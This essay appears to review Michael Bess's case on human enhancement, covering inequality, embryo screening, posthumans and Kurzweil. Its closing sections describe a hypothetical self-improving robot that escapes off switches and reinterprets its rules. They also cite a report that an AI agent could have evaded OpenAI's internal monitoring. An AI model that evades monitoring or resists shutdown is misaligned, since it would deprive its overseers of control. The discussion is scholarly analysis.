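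Universal access would probably make things worse for people who refuse enhancement. While enhancement is expensive, people without it are the majority and can outvote the rest. Once it is free, they are a minority, and others will be tempted to say that they chose their disadvantage. Under the Swedish option, enhancement is only really optional if people can refuse it and still have a decent life, so a society that gave everyone access would also need to protect those who refused.

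In "Icarus 2.0" Bess found it "not at all clear" that highly enhanced and unmodified people could live together peacefully. He told Kuryla that some enhancements would divide the public as passionately as abortion does. Kornienko is less worried, noting that academic mathematicians reason far better than most people and professional basketball players are far taller and stronger, yet neither group has produced a movement to dominate everyone else. That is some reassurance about hatred, but people who refuse enhancement could lose out even if nobody hates them. Basketball players mostly take jobs in basketball, whereas people with superior memory and stamina would compete for nearly every job.

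### One species or several

Bess also expects people to identify strongly with their enhancements and form groups with others who have similar ones, which could lead to new prejudices, rivalries and conflict. He thinks these groups might eventually become separate species.

Kornienko tests this last step against biology. Any two people differ at about three million places in their DNA, or one in every thousand, while a modern human and a Neanderthal differ at about three in every thousand. Even if two in a thousand were enough for a new species, enhanced people would have to differ from everyone else at about six million places, which she thinks enhancement is very unlikely to achieve. A difference in DNA may not be enough either, since humans and Neanderthals had children together and groups normally become separate species only after they stop interbreeding.

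Two groups can stop interbreeding quickly. On the Galápagos Islands, immigrant finches bred with local ones, and their hybrid offspring had such large beaks that local birds would not mate with them. Within two generations the hybrids were breeding only with each other. Kornienko grants that enhanced people might find unenhanced people unattractive, but doubts that marriages between the two groups would stop altogether. Gene editing could make conception between them impossible, for instance by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other. But parents would have no reason to want a child who could not have children with most of the population. She concludes that only a totalitarian state in full control of reproduction could split the species.

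Kornienko's case against separate species is convincing, but Bess's argument would lose very little without a successor species, because most of what he fears could still happen. Drugs and implants could never create a species, because children don't inherit them, but they could divide people into hostile groups. Kornienko also argues that parents will want different things for their children, so there will be no uniform race of superhumans. That counts against two opposing species, but it fits Bess's picture of many groups rather well. She recognises, too, that racists have treated others as a different kind of human with no genetic reason for it, and that the public might see enhanced people the same way.

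### Fukuyama and equal rights

Fukuyama worries less about competition than about rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that human nature is a source of our most basic values and limits which political orders are possible. According to *notes our posthuman future*, a reader's summary of the book, he is more concerned about engineering the genes of the whole species than about any other development he examines. He thinks people have equal rights because they share some essential quality, which he calls Factor X and never quite defines. If biotechnology altered that quality in some people, he argues, the belief in equal rights would lose its foundation.

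Bess agrees with much of this. He rejects the theory that people are born as blank slates, and in "Icarus 2.0" he warned against "eroding the foundations of equality and human dignity". But his appendices on human nature and dignity do not discuss Fukuyama's argument about equal rights. He groups Fukuyama with Kass as conservatives who want society to mobilise in defence of human nature. In the appendix on dignity, he cites Fukuyama's book only in a footnote, alongside Kass's.

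Bess and Fukuyama differ over what inequality of ability would do. On Bess's view of dignity, an implant that doubled a woman's memory would give her no claim to extra rights. This answers Fukuyama as long as everyone is clearly human. But Bess also says that a being either is a human person, with full dignity, or is not one and has no human dignity. Since he expects some people to enhance themselves until they are no longer clearly human, he will eventually face Fukuyama's question about what rights such beings would have and what they would owe everyone else.

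Fukuyama's argument is stronger as a prediction than as logic. Democracies give the same vote to a brilliant mathematician and to someone who can barely count, so equal rights don't require equal abilities. But slaveholders denied rights to people who fully shared their nature, and a large, real difference would give anyone who wanted privileges a better excuse. The philosophers Rebecca Roache and Julian Savulescu, whose reply Browne and Clarke report, say that if Factor X is so valuable, Fukuyama can't object to enhancing it. This misses his concern that if equal rights depend on a quality everyone shares, giving some people more of it would threaten those rights.

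Both Fukuyama and Kass appeal to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a world government breeds people in castes. Browne and Clarke object that nobody in the novel has enhanced intelligence. The government makes the lower castes by exposing foetuses to alcohol and depriving them of oxygen, and it breeds the upper castes to be only as clever as their jobs require. Fukuyama concedes that no one there is hurt and everyone gets what they want, but he complains that people no longer struggle, love or have families. So the novel is a reasonable warning about contentment without freedom, but poor evidence about a society in which some people have become much more able than others. The objection barely affects Bess's argument about class, which he illustrates with *Gattaca* and *Limitless*.

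### The market in embryos

Parents can already pay for a weak version of what Bess fears. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict height, body mass index, hair and eye colour, and intelligence. *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026) reports that a rival company, Herasight, charges $25,000, and that the choice between embryos may depend on differences in risk of less than one percent. At that price the service is for the well-off, as Bess predicted.

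The benefit is much less certain. Tests for a disease such as sickle cell anaemia look for a particular mutation in a single gene, but many genes and a person's surroundings influence intelligence. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations have called the start-ups' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but this is an estimate and does not prove a real benefit, as *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (Radar Digital, 2026) explains.

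Even if the estimate is right and 14.3 points separate the highest-scoring embryo from the lowest, parents who pick the highest gain only about half of that, or seven points, over parents who leave the choice to chance. A child who would have had an average score would then beat about two-thirds of people instead of half. That is a useful gain, but good teaching and hard work could make up for it, and it is far smaller than the advantage genetically selected people have in *Gattaca*. So far the rich are buying a small and unproven advantage, though parents face competitive pressure whether or not the product works.

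Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, finds the business sinister. "Eugenics" fits the aim of choosing better-born children, but here parents choose rather than the state, so the danger is closer to Bess's race among families than to Huxley's government.

Screening cannot add the extraordinary abilities that Bess imagines, so parents who wanted them would need germline editing. Kornienko writes that germline editing is banned worldwide and that CRISPR, the leading method, is still not safe or reliable enough. The ban does not cover screening, and it is weaker in some countries than in others. The US Congress began blocking trials in 2015 through a clause in the annual budget, which it has to keep renewing. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be made safe.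 Its stated aim is to prevent disease, and Bess expects the tools of enhancement to arrive through medical work of this kind.

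## Posthumans and self-improving machines

Bess most fears changes that go far beyond embryo screening and would take people outside the human range, and he has a separate policy for them. According to Messerly's summary of the book, Bess sorts enhancements into three levels. Low-level enhancements raise abilities within today's range. Mid-level ones take a person beyond that range but leave her recognisably human. High-level ones make her posthuman, with abilities so far above ours that she is no longer clearly human.

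Bess would let people adopt low-level enhancements one at a time, restrict the middle level for now, and postpone the posthuman level until people know far more about it. He hopes society can gradually relax the other restrictions as it gets used to small changes. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* explains that transhumanists would leave most of these decisions to individuals, or to parents when the change affects a child.

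The two sides use "posthuman" somewhat differently. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, applies the word to anyone with at least one general capacity, in health, intellect or emotion, far above what any human can now reach without new technology. A man still vigorous at 170 would qualify, even if he thought and talked like everyone else. Bess would probably put that man at the middle level of enhancement, so some of what Bostrom defends is not what Bess fears most.

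Any boundary between the levels will be vague. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) lists four signs of a radical enhancement: an ability no unenhanced human could have, a serious dispute over moral status, a large change in vulnerability, and a breakdown in people's ability to relate to one another. The first sign isn't enough by itself, because an implant that let someone jump ten feet straight up, when the record is 5.4 feet, would hardly create a new kind of being.

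### Postponement instead of a ban

Bess thinks a ban on all enhancement would fail because buyers would turn to a black market or to more permissive countries. In "Icarus 2.0", as Randazzo quotes it, he wrote that a worldwide ban would need a "vast, draconian system of surveillance and regulation". Demand would come from ambitious parents as well as from greed, and Bess expects business interests and libertarians to strengthen it. But he says some dangers will justify banning "particular categories" of enhancement.

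A narrower ban could be evaded in the same ways. Ruhl (2016), in *A Legal Futurism Treasure Chest*, asks what would stop North Korea if the United States held back on moral grounds, and adds that international limits would require rigorous control of private experiments at home. Bess's partial answer is that a government that tolerates memory pills has much less to police. It can leave students alone and watch the few laboratories capable of rebuilding a brain, although this works only while radical enhancement needs large laboratories.

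His models are arms control and, as Kuryla notes, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol is the weaker model because no country gained an advantage from a damaged atmosphere, whereas a country with posthuman scientists might gain a great deal.

Arms control restrained rivals who stood to gain by cheating. In his overview of *Planet in Peril* (2022), a later book on threats to humanity, Bess recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites in the 1980s. But he also notes that about 13,000 nuclear weapons still exist. The Cold War is a better precedent for slowing a dangerous technology than for preventing it, but slowing it may be enough to achieve postponement.

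### Whether the same person survives

The first of Bess's two main objections to creating posthumans now concerns identity. He argues that a person cannot greatly expand the structure of her mind and remain who she was. The old self would end and a new kind of being would take its place, so the person who wanted the new powers would not be there to enjoy them.

He makes the same point about copying a mind into a machine in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*. A scan of all the brain's activity at one moment would no more capture a person than a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth captures the symphony. Even a recording made over many years would produce something recognisably human only if it had a body with hormones, hunger and lapses of memory, and lived among friends and enemies. Enthusiasts are left with a poor choice between a faithful copy, which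 would be a sturdier version of an ordinary human, and a copy with wholly new powers, which would be somebody else.

Bostrom defends a slower route. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if seven conditions hold:

- the change adds or strengthens abilities without removing old ones;
- it happens gradually over a long time;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old abilities from time to time;
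- she keeps her memories and many of her desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits the story she tells about her life.

He then compares becoming posthuman with growing up. An adult differs enormously from the infant she once was. If she counts as the same person under a generous standard of identity, so should someone who becomes posthuman by similar degrees. Under a stricter standard, the human might not survive, but then neither did the infant, and nobody thinks it a misfortune that children grow up.

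The comparison has a weakness, because an infant has no career, marriage or settled convictions to lose. Bostrom partly allows for this by imagining a Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to become posthuman. He agrees that the change might be bad for Bloggs, but replies that most people have no commitment that rules out becoming posthuman, and that greater abilities could help them keep many of their promises better.

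A very long life raises a similar problem. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that someone who lived forever would exhaust the projects that shaped her life, and then face either boredom or new projects that might as well belong to someone else. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, answer that people choose projects to fit the time they expect to have. Someone who expected to live for centuries could plan to write a book in every major language.

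Bostrom is more convincing where the change is gradual. Bess's objection is stronger against uploading, which meets few of the seven conditions if he is right about what a scan leaves out. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* adds that those who want to upload usually say a person is only a pattern, which a machine could continue, but that this view makes it hard to explain why anyone should care so much about surviving. The loss of identity is mainly a reason for a person to refuse the change. A government would need a further reason to forbid it, such as danger to other people.

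### What posthumans might do

Bess's second objection is that nobody knows how posthumans would treat the rest of humanity. He calls it "the height of folly and irresponsibility" to create them before finding out. He also fears what their arrival would do to a society that enhancement had already divided.

Bostrom accepts much of the premise. In *Transhumanist Values*, he writes that humans may be as unable to imagine a posthuman's concerns as chimpanzees are to understand human ones. His defence of becoming posthuman does not answer Bess here, because he explicitly sets aside risks and social consequences and asks only whether such a life could be good for the person living it. Both men could be right, since a life that is wonderful for the person living it can still be terrible for others.

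Messerly thinks even a huge gamble is justified, because humanity will almost certainly die out unless it transforms itself radically. The idea is old. Issues in Science and Technology's *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* quotes the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who warned in 1963, with pollution and nuclear war in mind, that man might destroy himself "unless he grows less 'human'".

Even if Messerly is right about the long run, it may be better to wait. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in a thousand each year, and that becoming posthuman would remove it completely. Waiting fifty years would then mean about a five percent chance of extinction, but it would be worthwhile if study during that time made the transformation itself more than five percentage points safer. Messerly gives no figures, and his case holds only if the yearly danger is high or the value of further study is low. Posthumans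 would also have to reduce the danger, but the threats that worried Lederberg came from human technology, and cleverer beings would build more powerful technology.

If people can learn what posthumans are like only by creating them, postponement will never end. Brennan suggests a way around this in reply to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. Agar argues that a radically enhanced adult would find her earlier life so dull and irrelevant that her past self would in effect die. Brennan replies that the harm comes from the size of the step. A society could enhance itself moderately, live with the result for a generation, and then repeat the process. Eventually its members would be radically enhanced by today's standards, though none of them would have gone through a radical change.

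Brennan accepts that no enhancement may take a person far above her own baseline, measured from about the age of two. Later generations would therefore have to receive some enhancements before birth or in infancy, when they had no developed identity to lose. Each generation could vote to stop, and if the only available next step were radical, society should not take it.

This is awkward for Bess because it is close to his own policy. He too would start small and relax the restrictions as people adapt. In *Planet in Peril* he praises small changes for accumulating like compound interest until the results are revolutionary, though he is talking about political reform. A reviewer who approved each enhancement separately could approve every step to posthumanity without ever considering the end result. To prevent this, Bess would need to compare the people each new proposal would produce with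 today's humans as well as with the previous version.

Bess has an objection to Brennan's timetable, which depends on changing children who cannot consent. He made the same complaint about the musician's genes. Gradual change also doesn't protect people who refuse it. Brennan compares them to the Amish and admits that they could live beside people radically more able than they are.

### Kurzweil's curve

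Kurzweil sees far less room for choice. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that AI will do everything humans can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. He calls the second event the Singularity and holds that a "law of accelerating returns" makes it inevitable.

Bess first objects to the idea of inevitability. In an interview that Afflictor excerpts, he says that most historians of technology think technology and society shape each other, so people have a say in what they develop and how they use it. This seems to conflict with the first premise of his book, which Ruhl reports as "It's almost certainly going to happen." The two claims are compatible if Bess means that some kind of enhancement is coming and that people can influence which kind. But the more certain he is that enhancement is coming,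 the less he can promise about people's influence over it.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess also attacks the mathematics. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that all the technological progress of the twentieth century would take only twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. The same amount of progress would then take fourteen years, and then seven. Bess continues the halving to the fifteenth period, when a twentieth century's worth of progress would take 14 ÷ 2¹⁴ years, or about seven and a half hours, which he rounds to eight. The fifteen periods together last just under 28 years, although Bess says 27.

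That is absurd, but part of the absurdity comes from the halving. If the periods kept halving forever, infinite progress would fit into 28 years, which exponential growth cannot produce. Kurzweil usually claims that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. On that assumption, the first two periods would last roughly twelve and a half and six and a half years, close to his fourteen and seven, but later ones would shrink more slowly, and the fifteenth would last about eleven months. That pace would still be bewildering, but arithmetic alone is not enough to dismiss it.

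Bess argues more generally that exponential growth always stops in the physical world. In a nuclear explosion, each split atom releases neutrons that split two more, until the fuel runs out or blows apart. About eighty doublings would use up every atom in a kilogram of uranium. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil agrees that any single technology levels off, but replies that another then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He also accepts that physics sets a final limit, which he thinks is very far away.

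The history of computing supports Kurzweil, but a technology that reaches its limits does not always have a successor. Airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Bess is right that exponential growth in computing must end at some point, but his argument cannot show that it will end before machines surpass people.

Bess also accuses Kurzweil of treating history like an acorn growing into an oak, with its outcome set from the start. He finds the same faith in the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, and says that nobody could confirm or refute it without standing outside history. He adds that a guaranteed happy ending is hard to believe in when Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war in October 1962. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's belief that intelligence is destined to fill the universe, but it doesn't apply to his dated predictions,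 which anyone can check when the year arrives.

### The robot that redesigns itself

Bess thinks limits on growth do not guarantee that machines will stay harmless. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the book's second-to-last appendix, he imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and a human wish to better itself. The robot examines its body and software, finds dozens of possible improvements and makes them. Now cleverer, it repeats the process. The third round takes about half as long as the first, and within weeks the robot's designers no longer recognise it.

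The robot follows the same kind of accelerating curve that Bess ridicules in Kurzweil. His example of the bomb resolves the contradiction, because a chain reaction that soon stops can still destroy a city. But this also means that the limits he describes offer little protection against the machines he fears.

Such a machine might treat people kindly. It might also ignore them, as people ignore the microbes in their intestines, or mine their bodies for trace elements. Some writers propose to prevent such harm with an off switch, a built-in morality, or rules like the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Bess answers that a truly autonomous machine would find a way around the switch, revise its morality and reinterpret the laws. He argues that people must therefore choose between limited machines they can control and autonomous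 ones they cannot. He invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a possibly catastrophic technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, and concludes that nobody should build autonomous machines until they are "completely certain" that the machines would do no harm.

The either/or is partly a matter of definition. If "autonomous" means able to escape any control, then autonomous machines are uncontrollable, but this doesn't show that a machine with human-level abilities must be autonomous in that sense. Being able to change one's values is also different from wanting to. A mother could perhaps train herself to stop loving her children, but her love gives her a strong reason not to. A machine with good values might keep its values for the same reason, but so would a machine with bad values, and its designers might not know which they had built.

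Bess also assumes that controllable machines must be of limited use. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews an alternative from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which many systems with narrow tasks together amount to superintelligence. It also discusses pressures that could still lead developers to build machines that pursue goals of their own. Drexler's model weakens the claim that people must give up usefulness for safety, but it does not show that companies will choose the safer design.

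Complete certainty that a machine is safe is too much to ask, since no medicine or human child meets that standard. Bess asks less of posthumans, wanting only to know "a great deal more" about them, and he doesn't explain why the standard should be higher for machines. Because a catastrophe might be irreversible, it is reasonable to demand very strong evidence of safety before building a self-improving machine. But demanding certainty turns postponement into a permanent ban and ignores whatever harm the machine might have prevented.

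By 2022 Bess had moved towards a third option. In the *Planet in Peril* chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he expects machines to improve their own software and hardware, and says they will need to be able to refuse certain human commands. He also expects arms races to push countries and companies ahead with little regard for safety. A later chapter, *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (2022), supports what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "humble AI". Russell would give a machine one broad aim, to satisfy human preferences, but never let it be completely certain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them.

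Russell's machine would be highly capable and still accept correction, a combination that Bess's earlier argument had ruled out. His objection remains, because a clever enough machine might decide that it understood people's preferences better than they did. But the question is now whether a particular design would work, which researchers can study, so Bess wants safety research to have a much higher priority.

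AI in 2026 fits neither option in Bess's original choice. It writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so something like the robot's cycle has begun, with people still in charge, though their control is incomplete. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported several ways an AI agent inside OpenAI could have avoided the company's monitoring. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent machines and systems showing listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. That is close to what Bess wanted in 2015. Casar has since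 given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would forbid what Bess's robot does. This ban resembles Bess's proposal to prohibit particular categories of enhancement. An American law would not stop a laboratory in another country, and in *Planet in Peril* Bess wants a reformed United Nations to coordinate the regulation of dangerous technologies.
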